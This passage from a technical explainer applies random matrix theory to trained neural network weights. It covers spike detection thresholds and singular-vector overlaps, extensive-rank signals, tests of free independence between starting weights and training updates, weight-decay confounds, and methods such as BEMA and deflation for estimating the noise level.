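| 0.85 | 1.668 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 1.707 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 1.50 | 1.988 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 3.00 | 3.252 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

A spike of 1.5 is easy to see in the spectrum but not in the individual weights. If u and v are spread evenly over their coordinates, the spike changes each weight by about 0.001, a twentieth of the noise. It stands out in the spectrum because all 2.4 million small changes follow one pattern.

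Its singular value of 1.988 overstates its strength by about a third. Solving the outlier formula for θ² corrects this:

θ² = ½[ν² − σ²(1 + 1/A) + √((ν² − σ²(1 + 1/A))² − 4σ⁴/A)].

The spike of 0.85 is above the threshold but would be hard to recognize. Its outlier is only 0.005 above the edge, and in a layer of this size the largest singular value of pure noise varies by about that much between random draws.

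### Why the singular vectors are only partly right

The equation for x above also explains the imperfect overlaps. The component of x along each eigenvector of B is proportional to v's component along it, divided by λ − λᵢ. When λ is far from the bulk, these denominators are nearly equal, so x is nearly parallel to v. When λ is close to the bulk, the denominators for the top noise eigenvectors are much smaller than the rest, so x tilts towards them. The squared overlap is −1/(θ²G′(λ)), where G′ is the slope of G. For semicircular noise this is 1 − σ²/θ².

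For a rectangular matrix, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi obtain a different value on each side. In the notation used here, the squared overlaps are

(1 − σ⁴/(Aθ⁴)) / (1 + σ²/(Aθ²)) for v, and (1 − σ⁴/(Aθ⁴)) / (1 + σ²/θ²) for u.

The observed left singular vector is less accurate than the right one because noise adds σ² to the squared length of Wv but only σ²/4 to that of Wᵀu. For the spike of 1.5, the observed right vector is about 25 degrees away from v and the left one about 39 degrees away from u. A larger matrix would not reduce these angles, since they depend only on θ/σ and A. The top singular vector of a layer, which researchers may interpret as "the learned direction", is therefore a mixture of learned structure and leftover noise.

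If several spikes have the same strength, each observed singular vector is an arbitrary mixture of the spikes' own singular vectors, and only the subspace they span is recoverable. *Mesoscopic Rectangular Spikes under Subspace Local Laws* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that for Gaussian noise the outlier and overlap formulas still hold when the number of spikes grows with the matrix, as long as that number becomes a vanishing fraction of q. The strengths may be equal or arbitrarily close.

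The overlap in the table rises continuously from zero, which also depends on the edge of the noise. At the usual square-root edge, the slope of G becomes infinite and the overlap vanishes. Bocchi and colleagues studied noise whose density falls to zero faster than linearly. The slope then stays finite, so the overlap jumps to a positive value at the threshold. In finite matrices of this kind, outliers with a clear overlap also appear well below the theoretical threshold and vary strongly from sample to sample. The sharp threshold of 0.784 therefore applies only if the layer's noise has a square-root edge.

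### A spike below the threshold

In the example layer, a spike of 0.7 produces no outlier. The largest singular value stays at the edge of the bulk, so comparing the spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur curve would not reveal the spike. The corresponding singular vectors are almost perpendicular to u and v.

The spike still affects what the layer does. If the input is v, the component of the output along u is uᵀWv = 0.7 + uᵀNv. The noise term has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the signal is 35 times as large as the noise. A later layer that uses the component along u would receive the signal almost perfectly. The spike is invisible in the spectrum only because the singular value decomposition covers all directions, and among so many, the noise alone stretches some by a factor of 1.66.

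Other statistical tests can detect a spike slightly better than looking for outliers. El Alaoui (2018), in *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model*, analyzed the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with and without a spike. In a region below the threshold, this ratio has Gaussian fluctuations in large matrices, so the best possible test beats guessing, but no test is certain to be right.

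A spike that grows gradually during training also passes through this invisible range. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) describes the transition in a teacher–student model, where a direction aligned with the teacher separates from the random bulk of the student's matrix during training. In the example layer, a spike that grew steadily from 0 to 1.5 would spend the first half of its growth below the threshold. A layer without an outlier may therefore still have learned something.

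### Signals with many directions

Training may well change a layer in hundreds of directions instead of a few. If the rank r of the signal grows in proportion to q, the signal has extensive rank, and the bulk no longer stays in place. *Singular vectors of sums of rectangular random matrices* (Landau, Mel and Ganguli, 2023) studies this regime, and *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) works out where the spectrum splits.

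Forner and colleagues used the replica trick, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but their result agrees with an equation that mathematicians had already proved. It is equivalent to the rectangular noise equation of the previous section. With the shorthands c = 1 − σ²G/A and w = cz − σ²(1 − 1/A), that equation reads G = c · g(cw), where g is the Stieltjes transform of SᵀS. Suppose the signal consists of r spikes of equal strength θ, and write β = r/q for the rank ratio. Then g(u) = (1 − β)/u + β/(u − θ²), and the equation becomes

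G w (cw − θ²) = cw − (1 − β)θ².

Both c and w contain G, so this is a polynomial of degree four in G. Only one of its four roots gives a density that is never negative, and that density is the spectrum.

The theory for a few spikes is the limit of small β. When β is zero, the factor cw − θ² cancels from both sides and leaves Gw = 1, which is the Marchenko–Pastur law. The cancellation fails only where cw = θ², and solving for z there gives the outlier formula again.

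When β is not small, the outliers merge into a second bulk. Forner and colleagues simulated matrices with A = 2, q = 1,000 and a rank ratio of 20%. With a weak signal, the spectrum was a single deformed bulk. As they raised θ, it split into a noise bulk with 80% of the values and a signal bulk with the other 20%, as the theory predicts.

The split requires a stronger signal than a single outlier does. For small β, Forner and colleagues find

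θ²/σ² ≈ 1/√A + (3/2) · (1 + √A)^(2/3) / A^(5/6) · β^(1/3)

at the point where the bulk splits. The cube root comes from a competition between two distances. Suppose θ²/σ² exceeds the single-spike threshold by a small amount ε. The gap between the outliers and the bulk then grows like ε². Meanwhile, the outliers of the r equal spikes spread into a band whose width grows like √(βε). The band clears the bulk only when ε² is larger than √(βε), and this happens once ε is larger than about β^(1/3).

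Because of the cube root, even a few extra directions have a large effect. In the example layer, a rank ratio of 1% is about eight spikes. This raises the critical value of θ²/σ² from 0.5 to about 0.71 to leading order, or about 0.74 if we solve the full equation. The threshold in θ for a separate signal bulk therefore rises from 0.784 to about 0.95. Square matrices are more sensitive, with the exact critical value of θ²/σ² rising from 1 to about 1.59.

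Between the two thresholds, the spikes stretch the bulk without splitting it. A single spike of strength 0.89 would appear at about 1.675, while eight such spikes extend the bulk's upper edge from 1.663 to about 1.71. These figures are rough because the theory describes continuous densities and eight is a small number of spikes. A researcher would see a bulk that extends slightly too far to the right, with no gap to show where the signal begins.

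Strong signals spread out too. When θ is much larger than σ, the approximate density that Forner and colleagues derive for the signal bulk puts the singular values within about σ√(2β/A) of the bulk's centre. In the example layer, eight spikes of strength exactly 3 would therefore appear between about 3.17 and 3.33. They would look like eight features of different strengths, although the differences come entirely from the noise.

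The required strength is highest at intermediate rank ratios and falls again as β approaches 1. Near full rank, the signal forms the main bulk, and if the signal is strong enough, the few directions that training did not change appear as outliers below that bulk.

A broad signal also makes it harder for a separate strong spike to stand out. *Outliers in the spectrum of large deformed unitarily invariant models* (Belinschi, Bercovici and colleagues, 2018) shows that a spike with eigenvalue θ produces an outlier at any point ρ outside the bulk where ω(ρ) = θ, with ω the subordination function of the previous section. In the earlier example of a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues ±1 plus semicircular noise of standard deviation 0.5, if the first matrix has one extra eigenvalue θ, it must exceed 1.36 to produce an outlier, compared with 0.5 in noise alone. An extra eigenvalue of 1.5 appears at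 1.80, just past the edge at 1.76, and its squared overlap is 0.48, compared with 0.89 in noise alone. For other kinds of noise, a single spike can produce several outliers, so the number of outliers need not equal the number of learned directions.

Many weak signals together can look almost exactly like noise. Suppose the example layer contains 230 spikes (a rank ratio of 30%), each of strength 0.7, too weak to be visible on its own. The self-consistent equation gives a single bulk from 0.575 to 1.797, wider than the original 0.554 to 1.663. But a researcher who doesn't know σ has to estimate it from the trained matrix. Matching the average squared singular value raises σ² from 1.229 to 1.376, and the refitted Marchenko–Pastur curve runs from 0.586 to 1.759. Only about five of the 768 singular values would lie beyond its upper edge, and the rest would look like slightly stronger noise.

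## Testing free independence in trained networks

The predictions so far assume that the random and learned parts of a trained layer are in generic position relative to each other. Mathematicians have proved similar statements about untrained networks, but their proofs do not cover the starting weights W₀ and the change ΔW that training makes to them. There are good reasons to expect W₀ and ΔW to be related, and anyone who has kept the starting weights can measure how closely.

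### What the proofs cover

A ReLU layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and then sets every negative entry of the result to zero. For a given input, this second step acts like a diagonal matrix D, with a one wherever Wx is positive and a zero elsewhere. In *Tensor Programs III*, Yang (2020) proved that W and D become freely independent as the width of an untrained network grows, which is surprising because D depends on W. The theorem holds for random Gaussian weights in almost any architecture. Earlier calculations of how signals grow or fade in deep networks had assumed this independence without proof.

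The dependence vanishes because Wx fixes only what W does to one direction out of thousands and leaves the rest as random as before. Collins and Hayase (2021) prove this for random orthogonal weights in *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron*. They choose coordinates in which the dependence between W and D sits in a single row or column, then multiply the rest of W by a fresh random rotation, which leaves every hidden unit of the network unchanged. One row out of N hardly affects an average over the whole matrix, so the dependence disappears as N grows.

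These results require the width to grow while the depth stays fixed, which is why *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) takes the limit of infinite width first. They also concern W and D, which the network multiplies, whereas the baseline for a trained layer adds W₀ and ΔW. In a footnote, Yang explicitly makes no claim about trained weights. The argument about information also weakens during training, because a thousand steps with 128 examples each send 128,000 vectors through a layer that may have only a few hundred dimensions.

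Other researchers are wary of assuming free independence even in untrained networks. In *A Comprehensive and Modularized Statistical Framework for Gradient Norm Equality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2020) call it "difficult to verify" and develop a framework that needs only the first two moments of each spectrum, which requires weaker conditions.

### Mixed moments

The earlier definition of free independence also provides a test. In symbols, with φ(M) for the average diagonal entry of a square matrix M, two large symmetric matrices A and B are free if

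φ(P₁(A) Q₁(B) P₂(A) Q₂(B) … Pₖ(A) Qₖ(B)) → 0

as the matrices grow, for every k and for all polynomials with φ(Pᵢ(A)) = φ(Qᵢ(B)) = 0. Averages of such products are called mixed moments.

To apply the test, first centre both matrices by subtracting φ(A) from the diagonal of A and φ(B) from the diagonal of B. The lowest mixed moment is then φ(AB), which has to be zero. It is also zero for many matrices that are not free, including the two diagonal matrices of coin tosses from earlier. The simplest check that tells those apart from free matrices is

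φ(ABAB) = 0.

If A and B commute and their eigenvalues are paired at random, φ(ABAB) equals φ(A²)φ(B²), which is positive. Dividing by that value gives a convenient scale,

p = φ(ABAB) / (φ(A²)φ(B²)),

which is 0 for free matrices and 1 for commuting ones with randomly paired eigenvalues.

Movassagh and Edelman (2011), in *Density of States of Quantum Spin Systems from Isotropic Entanglement*, used this scale to study chains of interacting quantum particles. The energy levels of such a chain are the eigenvalues of a sum of two matrices, one for the odd-numbered links and one for the even-numbered links. Each matrix is easy to diagonalize, but the two do not commute. The true spectrum lay between the predictions for commuting and free matrices. A weighted average of the two curves, with the weight p on the commuting one chosen to match the fourth moment, described it well. In an example where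 each link had eigenvalues ±1, p was 0.046, so the matrices were almost free. However, they proved that p tends to 1 as the chain gets longer, so larger matrices are not always closer to being free.

Passing the check does not prove free independence either. A counterexample uses two matrices that each reflect many separate planes, as in the earlier ±1 example, where the sum of two reflections whose axes meet at an angle α has eigenvalues ±2 cos α. The product AB rotates each plane by 2α, so φ(ABAB) is the average of cos 4α. If α is 22.5 degrees in half of the planes and 67.5 degrees in the other half, both φ(AB) and φ(ABAB) are zero. The averages of the second, fourth and sixth powers of the sum's eigenvalues are 2, 6 and 20, the same as for free matrices. But the eigenvalues take only four values, about ±0.77 and ±1.85, whereas free convolution gives a continuous spread from −2 to 2. The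 first moment to differ is the eighth, which is 68 instead of 70. Chen, Van Voorhis and Edelman (2012), in *Partial freeness of random matrices*, call such pairs partially free and classify them by the order at which their mixed moments first differ from the free values.

They also give an example of free matrices that are deterministic. Place an even number of points on a ring. Let A swap points 1 and 2, points 3 and 4, and so on, and let B swap points 2 and 3, points 4 and 5, and so on around the ring. Each matrix has eigenvalues ±1. AB moves every point two places along the ring, so its diagonal is zero, as is the diagonal of each of its powers until the points have gone all the way round. Every mixed moment vanishes as the ring grows, and the spectrum of A + B tends to the arcsine law. Free independence therefore should not be rejected for ΔW solely because ΔW comes from training rather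 than chance.

Mixed moments of rectangular matrices are defined when the products are square. For a weight matrix, the lowest is φ(W₀ᵀΔW), which is proportional to the sum over all weights of the starting value times the change. Dividing this sum by the Frobenius norms of W₀ and ΔW gives the cosine between them. Free independence requires this moment to be zero. At the next order, it requires φ(W₀ᵀΔW W₀ᵀΔW) to be zero and φ(W₀ᵀW₀ ΔWᵀΔW) to equal φ(W₀ᵀW₀)φ(ΔWᵀΔW). The second of these conditions fails if, for instance, training mostly changes the input directions that W₀ already stretches most. The same condition applies on the output side, with W₀W₀ᵀ and ΔWΔWᵀ in place of W₀ᵀW₀ and ΔWᵀΔW.

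### Comparing with a randomly rotated update

Checking all the mixed moments is impossible in practice, and the high-order ones are too noisy to estimate well. Chen, Van Voorhis and Edelman recommend comparing the spectrum of A + B with the free convolution of the spectra of A and B. This comparison doesn't require any transforms. An independent random rotation Q makes A and QBQᵀ free, so the spectrum of A + QBQᵀ is the free convolution, up to small fluctuations. Movassagh and Edelman computed their free prediction this way.

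The same reasoning gives a control for trained layers. A weight matrix has separate left and right singular vectors, so the control needs two rotations, a p by p matrix U and a q by q matrix V. The steps below require the initial checkpoint (the weights saved before training).

1. Subtract the starting weights from the trained ones to get ΔW.
2. Compute the singular values of the trained matrix, W₀ + ΔW.
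3. Draw U and V at random, for example from the QR decomposition of a Gaussian matrix (with the signs chosen so that R has a positive diagonal).
4. Compute the singular values of W₀ + UΔWV.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times to see how much the result varies by chance.

The rotations keep the singular values of ΔW and destroy only the relation between its singular vectors and those of W₀. If the trained spectrum differs from the rotated spectra by more than they differ from each other, W₀ and ΔW are not free. For Gaussian starting weights, a simpler method is to add the unrotated ΔW to a fresh random draw of W₀.

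Comparing numbers is better than comparing plots, which can look much alike, as in Fisher and colleagues' example. The average fourth power, the positions of the edges and the list of outliers are all more sensitive than a histogram. Even if these agree, the matrices may still have relations that don't affect the spectrum, as with partially free matrices, where such relations appear only at high orders.

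### Weight decay, a mismatch without learning

A mismatch in this test shows that W₀ and ΔW are related, but they can be related without any learning. The simplest example is weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, usually by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. With an average learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.1, weight decay shrinks the weights by 30% in about 3,600 steps.

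Suppose that nothing else happens, because the training data contain nothing to learn. Then ΔW = −0.3W₀. Seen on its own, ΔW looks like a noise matrix with scale 0.3σ, and free convolution adds the variances of the two parts. The predicted noise scale is

√(1² + 0.3²) σ ≈ 1.044σ,

but the trained matrix is 0.7W₀, so its true noise scale is 0.7σ. In the earlier example of a 3,072 by 768 layer with σ² ≈ 1.229, the predicted bulk runs from 0.58 to 1.74, while the true one runs from 0.39 to 1.16. The prediction has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size, since it has the spectrum widening when it shrinks. A researcher who took the gap as a sign of learned structure would find a great deal of it in a layer that has learned nothing.

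The lowest mixed moment catches this immediately, because the cosine between W₀ and ΔW is −1. There is also a simple repair. Compute the multiple of W₀ that comes closest to the trained matrix,

c = (sum of the products of matching entries of W and W₀) / (sum of the squared entries of W₀),

and treat cW₀ as the random part and W − cW₀ as the learned part. Here c is 0.7 and nothing is left over. In a real layer, the remainder can go through the rotation control in place of ΔW.

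The same layer can therefore pass a test of free independence with one way of splitting the matrix and fail with another. Berlyand and colleagues let the random part change during training and assume only that it is independent of the structured part at the end. The decayed layer satisfies this with a random part of 0.7W₀ and a structured part of zero. The disadvantage of this flexibility is that the random part isn't known in advance and has to be inferred from the trained spectrum.

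### How gradient descent ties the update to the starting weights

Weight decay makes ΔW depend on W₀ in a way that is easy to remove. Gradient descent also creates a subtler dependence, even in a single layer with one training example.

Take the 3,072 by 768 layer again. Suppose that its only task is to turn one input v, a unit vector, into a target output y of length 1.2. With squared error as the loss, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (y − Wv)vᵀ to W, and training ends when Wv = y. The total change is

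ΔW = (y − W₀v)vᵀ.

This is a single spike whose strength is the length of y − W₀v. Since y is unrelated to W₀v, this length is about √(1.44 + 1.229) ≈ 1.63. That is more than twice the detection threshold of 0.784, and the standard formula predicts an outlier at about 2.08.

The spectrum looks like noise, with no outlier, even though the layer has learned its task perfectly and ΔW is large. In coordinates where v is the first axis, the spike changes only the first column of the matrix. That column was W₀v, with a length of about 1.11, and is now y, with a length of 1.2. The other 767 columns keep their original random entries. One column that is slightly longer than the rest doesn't produce an outlier. A spike unrelated to W₀ would need a strength of only 0.46 to make the column this long, which is well below the threshold for an outlier.

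The standard formula fails because ΔW contains −W₀v. For the layer to produce y, training has to cancel the random weights' effect on v, and a large part of ΔW does only this. The rotation control shows this, because rotating the update removes the cancellation and the outlier at 2.08 appears. The mixed moments are much less sensitive to it, since a single direction contributes little to an average over 768. The cosine between W₀ and ΔW is only about −0.024, but random rotations give values of around ±0.0007, so it is still clear evidence that the two are related.

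The argument about columns works for any spike θuvᵀ as long as v is unrelated to W₀ and u depends on W₀ only through W₀v. The outlier then lies where an unrelated spike with squared strength

θ² + 2θ uᵀW₀v

would put it. The extra term can have either sign. If u points along W₀v, the spike amplifies what the random weights already do, and a strength of 0.25 is enough for an outlier instead of 0.784. If u points the opposite way, the strength has to exceed 2.47 before an outlier appears above the bulk. An opposing spike of strength 1.5 instead produces an outlier at 0.33, below the bulk's lower edge of 0.55. So a relation between ΔW and W₀ can hide learned directions, exaggerate them or move them to the wrong end of the spectrum.

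In a deep network, v also depends on W₀, because a layer's input comes from the layers below, which learn from error signals passed back through W₀ᵀ. When v passes forward through W₀ and back through W₀ᵀ, it returns as roughly σ²v plus noise. Entry i of W₀ᵀW₀v is vᵢ times the sum of the squared weights in column i, plus many cross terms. The squared weights add up to about σ², and the cross terms behave like fresh Gaussian noise, as Yang explains. In the example layer, the noise is half as long as the returning copy of v. The lower layers learn from signals that contain such copies, and at the next step their output passes through W₀ again.

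### A theory of dependent spikes

Lauditi and colleagues worked out how this feedback affects the spectrum. Let a(t) be the input to the layer at training step t, and let g(t) be the error signal at its output. Each step adds a spike proportional to g(t)a(t)ᵀ, so after S steps the trained matrix is W₀ plus S spikes. Each a(t) may depend on the earlier backward signals W₀ᵀg, and each g(t) may depend on the forward signals W₀a. They assume that S stays fixed while the layer grows.

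It tracks the dependence with two kinds of function. The correlation function C_a(t, s) is the average over neurons of the product of a(t) and a(s), and measures how similar the layer's inputs are at two steps. C_g does the same for the error signals. The response function R_a(t, s) measures how much a(t) would change if the backward signal at the earlier step s changed slightly, and R_g is its counterpart for g(t) and the forward signals. If the spikes were independent of W₀, both response functions would be zero.

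Forward signals then consist of two parts,

√A · W₀a(t) = u(t) + (σ²/A) Σₛ R_a(t, s) g(s).

The first part, u(t), is Gaussian noise with covariance σ²C_a. It would be the only part if a(t) were unrelated to W₀. The second part comes from earlier error signals that have returned through W₀. A matching equation describes the backward signals. Together, the two equations determine all four functions, so there is no need to simulate a large network.

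The outliers can be found with an argument like the one for a single spike. The singular vector of an outlier must be consistent with its own overlaps with the spike directions, which gives a system of linear equations. Each spike adds four unknowns, two overlaps and two responses, so with S spikes the coefficients form a 4S × 4S matrix. This matrix contains the correlation and response functions and the Stieltjes transform of W₀ᵀW₀. The system has a nonzero solution only at values of z where the determinant of the matrix is zero, and the square roots of those values are the outliers.

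For one spike with no responses, this determinant condition reduces to the standard outlier formula. For the layer with one training example, R_g is negative because the error y − Wv falls as Wv grows. The condition then gives the corrected strength derived above from the columns. The bulk keeps its Marchenko–Pastur shape in both cases.

Lauditi and colleagues tested the theory on a small network with three hidden layers and a ten-dimensional input, trained to reproduce a quadratic function of one combination of its inputs. The theory accurately predicted how the outliers of the hidden layers moved during training. However, the computation required grows with the cube of the number of spikes. For realistic tasks, they did not solve the outlier equations and tested only the general prediction of a fixed bulk with a few outliers, which is a much weaker test of the theory.

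### Where the bulk stays fixed and where it moves

Lauditi and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They trained residual networks (a standard design for images) with widths from 256 to 2,048 for 1,000 steps. In the layer they show, the bulk of the singular values stayed where it was at the start of training, and a handful of singular values moved out of it. These outliers followed nearly the same path at every width, so even the narrowest network behaved much like the infinitely wide one in the theory.

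It failed for two larger tasks. In a residual network of width 256 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the bulk of a hidden layer's spectrum shifted to the left and grew a tail past the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The bulk changed even more clearly in small GPT-style language models with widths from 192 to 1,536, trained on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their final spectra looked nothing like a fixed bulk with a few outliers.

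Lauditi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of outputs. In a linear network, each training step adds up to one spike per output. With ten outputs, the spikes from many steps overlap and stay within a few directions. The language models have about 50,000 outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary, far more than the width of any layer. A single step can therefore change a layer in a large share of its directions, and the theory's assumption of a fixed number of spikes no longer holds.

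To show that many outputs can reshape a bulk, they analyzed a linear network whose number of outputs grows in proportion to its size. After one step of gradient descent, the singular values no longer follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. In the simplest case, a very wide two-layer network with σ = 1, the squared singular values of the first layer all start at 1. With as many outputs as inputs and an update of unit size, one step spreads them over the range from 1 to 5. As the ratio of outputs to inputs grows, the spectrum looks more like that of a trained language model.

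Free probability also applies fully to this first step, because a layer's first update comes from the target and the other layers' weights, which are all independent of that layer's own W₀. From the second step on, the layers are correlated, and the analysis does not cover those steps. The theory therefore covers dependent spikes if there are few of them, and large numbers of directions for one step. Neither case covers a trained language model, which has both a large number of directions and a long history of feedback.

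The number of outputs is a plausible explanation, but the experiments don't isolate it. The CIFAR-10 networks used plain stochastic gradient descent, while the ImageNet network and the language models used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step separately. The language models also had a weight decay of 0.1, which by itself moves a bulk to the left, as in the constructed example. Training an ImageNet network on only ten of its classes, with everything else unchanged, would be a more direct test. Subtracting the best-fitting multiple of W₀ from the language models' weights and examining the remainder would be another.

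### Free decompression and its correction

*Spectral Estimation with Free Decompression* (Ameli, van der Heide et al., 2025) shows how easily researchers can take free independence for granted. It presents a method for estimating the spectrum of a matrix that is too large to compute with, given only a small piece of it. One application is to kernel matrices of neural networks, which record how similarly a network treats each pair of examples. The method picks some row numbers at random and keeps only the entries in those rows and the columns with the same numbers. It then computes the spectrum of this submatrix and extrapolates to the full size.

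The extrapolation uses a theorem of Alexandru Nica and Roland Speicher. If a matrix is in generic position relative to the coordinate axes, and a submatrix keeps a fraction α of its rows and columns, then

R_sub(w) = R_full(αw),

where R is the R-transform. Free decompression runs this rule in reverse. The 2025 paper presented the method as suitable for "virtually any class of matrices", including fixed matrices with no randomness of their own. The reasoning was that choosing the rows and columns at random would supply the free independence.

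The rule fails for some diagonal matrices. Suppose half the diagonal entries of a large diagonal matrix are 1 and half are −1. Keeping a random half of its rows and the matching columns gives a smaller diagonal matrix with the same split. The smaller matrix's second and fourth free cumulants are 1 and −1. To double the size, the rule multiplies these by 2 and 8, giving 2 and −8. The full matrix should then have an average squared eigenvalue of 2 and an average fourth power of −8 + 2 × 2² = 0, but no set of real numbers has these averages. The rule does work if the ±1 matrix is first rotated at random, in which case the eigenvalues of a random half follow an arcsine law between −1 and 1.

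Choosing rows at random only permutes the coordinate axes and does not rotate them into new directions. Chen, Van Voorhis and Edelman drew the same distinction for sums in 2012, where a random permutation gives only the ordinary convolution.

Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues, who developed the method, corrected the claim in *Free Decompression with Algebraic Spectral Curves* (2026) by restricting it to matrices that are asymptotically free from the choice of rows and columns. They showed that a matrix meets this condition if a random rotation leaves its distribution unchanged. This invariance isn't necessary, and their experiments suggest that the method can work well without it. In a later paper on deformed decompression, Ameli and colleagues traced the original claim to "an erroneous reading" of a paper by Nica. Sampling rows and columns at random does not guarantee free independence, because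 that requires a projection onto uniformly random directions.

The correction excludes covariance matrices, one of the most common kinds in statistics, and the paper derives a different extrapolation rule for them. The only spectra that satisfy both rules are scaled Marchenko–Pastur laws. One of the 2025 paper's main illustrations extrapolated a covariance matrix of pure noise from 1,000 rows to 32,000. Its spectrum follows a Marchenko–Pastur law exactly, so the extrapolation succeeded and could not have revealed the mistake.

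Ameli and colleagues note that there are still no numerical tools for checking whether a given matrix meets the condition. For a matrix of moderate size, one could use the rotation control, comparing a submatrix of A with the same submatrix of QAQᵀ. But free decompression is meant for matrices too large to rotate.

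## Fitting the random baseline to a real weight matrix

Companies that publish a trained model rarely publish its starting weights, so most researchers work from the trained matrix alone. They choose a noise matrix to compare it with, set the noise level σ, and decide how far beyond the edge of the noise spectrum a singular value must lie to count as an outlier. The noise level matters most, because a moderate error in σ can hide real outliers or create false ones.

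### Four possible baselines

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Documented starting distribution | The layer's shape and intended scale | Everything training did to the noise |
| Saved starting weights | The exact starting matrix | Everything training did to the noise |
| Random permutation of the trained entries | Every trained value, and so the total variance | The position of each value, including differences between rows |
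| Fitted Marchenko–Pastur law | The shape of the law for equal, independent noise | Everything about the trained matrix except one number, σ |

The documented distribution needs no fitting. Many networks use Glorot initialization, which gives each entry a variance of 2/(p + q), so σ² = 2A/(A + 1). In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) trained an image classifier whose first weight matrix is 3,072 by 1,024. For that shape, the formula gives an upper edge of 1.93. The Marchenko–Pastur curve they fitted after training had an upper edge near 2, so the scale of the noise had hardly changed.

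Documentation can be misleading, however. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) examines a square layer with Gaussian Glorot weights, whose squared singular values should have reached 4 before training but only reached about 3.2. A likely reason is that some software cuts the Gaussian off at two standard deviations without rescaling it, which lowers the variance by 23% and the edge to 3.1. A researcher who has the saved starting weights can avoid this problem by measuring the edge. In this layer, training left the width of the bulk about the same but raised the largest squared singular value to 7.2.

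Both of these baselines fail if training changes the scale of the noise. In the earlier 3,072 by 768 layer, for example, weight decay of 30% lowers the upper edge of the noise from 1.663 to 1.16. A learned spike of strength 1.2 then produces an outlier at 1.50, which is far above the remaining noise but below the edge of the starting matrix, so a comparison with the starting spectrum would miss it. The mismatch can grow as training continues. Berlyand and colleagues prove, for an idealized model with this kind of regularisation, that the random part and its bulk vanish in the limit of long training, while persistent spikes settle at fixed strengths.

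Permutation takes the scale from the trained matrix itself. The idea comes from parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965 for deciding how many underlying factors, such as skills, explain a table of test scores. The usual version shuffles each column of the table separately and keeps the factors whose singular values exceed those of the shuffled tables. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) gave the first rigorous explanation of why this works. Shuffling leaves independent noise statistically unchanged, but it breaks up a low-rank pattern and makes its largest singular value much smaller. The proof assumes that the matrices are large and that each factor is not too strong and involves more than a few variables.

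Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, shuffle all the entries of a layer's weight matrix together and fit a Marchenko–Pastur law to the spectrum of the shuffled matrix. They look for outliers that remain after shuffling. A later section covers these outliers.

The fourth baseline assumes the Marchenko–Pastur shape and adjusts σ until the curve matches the bulk. Fitting σ this way automatically accounts for weight decay, but it can also produce a curve for a matrix that has no Marchenko–Pastur bulk. When the curve fits badly, as it did for one of the image-model matrices that Berlyand and colleagues examined, its edge is a poor estimate of where the bulk ends.

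### How strong spikes hide weaker ones

The simplest estimate of σ² uses the variance of all the entries, but that variance includes the learned part. Each spike of strength θ adds θ² to the sum of the squared entries, and shuffling the entries doesn't remove that contribution.

Suppose the example layer contains twenty spikes of strength 5 and one of strength 1.5. The noise has a total squared size of 3,072 × 768 × 0.0004 ≈ 944, and the twenty strong spikes add 20 × 25 = 500. This inflates the entry variance by about 53% and raises the fitted edge by a factor of √1.53, from 1.663 to about 2.057. The spike of strength 1.5 produces an outlier at 1.988, which is well above the true noise edge but below the fitted one, so it is misclassified as noise. The same happens to every spike with a strength between 0.78 and 1.60.

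Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, call this effect shadowing and counter it by deflation. They subtract the strongest component from the matrix, recompute the noise level, and look for the next one. In the example layer, subtracting the twenty strongest components lowers the edge to about 1.64 and reveals the hidden outlier. Each subtraction also removes some noise, so this edge is slightly too low, and one or two noise values would probably cross it. Subtracting those would lower the edge again. Dobriban and Owen warn of this cascade and recommend subtracting only components strong enough to estimate well. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) argues that deflation does not fully remove shadowing.

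### Estimating σ from the middle of the spectrum

A few spikes barely change the middle of the spectrum, so σ can be estimated from there instead. Ke, Ma and Lin (2020) developed this idea into bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) in *Estimation of the number of spiked eigenvalues in a covariance matrix*. For a weight matrix, the steps are as follows.

1. Square the q singular values and sort them from largest to smallest.
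2. Discard the top 20% and the bottom 20%.
3. For each remaining value λₖ, find the value mₖ that has the same rank in a Marchenko–Pastur law with σ = 1 and the same aspect ratio.
4. Fit a straight line through the origin to the pairs (mₖ, λₖ). Its slope is the estimate of σ², which equals Σmₖλₖ / Σmₖ².

The line works because scaling σ² scales every squared singular value of pure noise by the same factor. In a simulation with 1,000 samples of 500 variables, ten spikes and a true noise variance of 2, BEMA gave 2.04. The estimate is slightly high because the spikes take the top ranks and move every noise value down the list, so BEMA compares each one with a slightly smaller mₖ. In the example layer, which has twenty-one spikes, the same effect raises the estimate of σ² by about 2% and puts the edge at about 1.68, still well below the outlier at 1.988.

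Gaussian broadening fits the density curve instead. It replaces each singular value νₖ with a small bell curve of width

sₖ = (νₖ₊₁₅ − νₖ₋₁₅)/2,

so the curves are narrow where singular values are crowded and wide where they are sparse. The average of all the bell curves is a smooth density. The method then chooses the σ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between this density and the Marchenko–Pastur density, taken at the observed singular values. (Staats and colleagues used the same window of 15.) Outliers have little influence on the fit because both densities are low there. Near a sharp edge, however, the bell curves blur the very feature that the researcher wants to locate.

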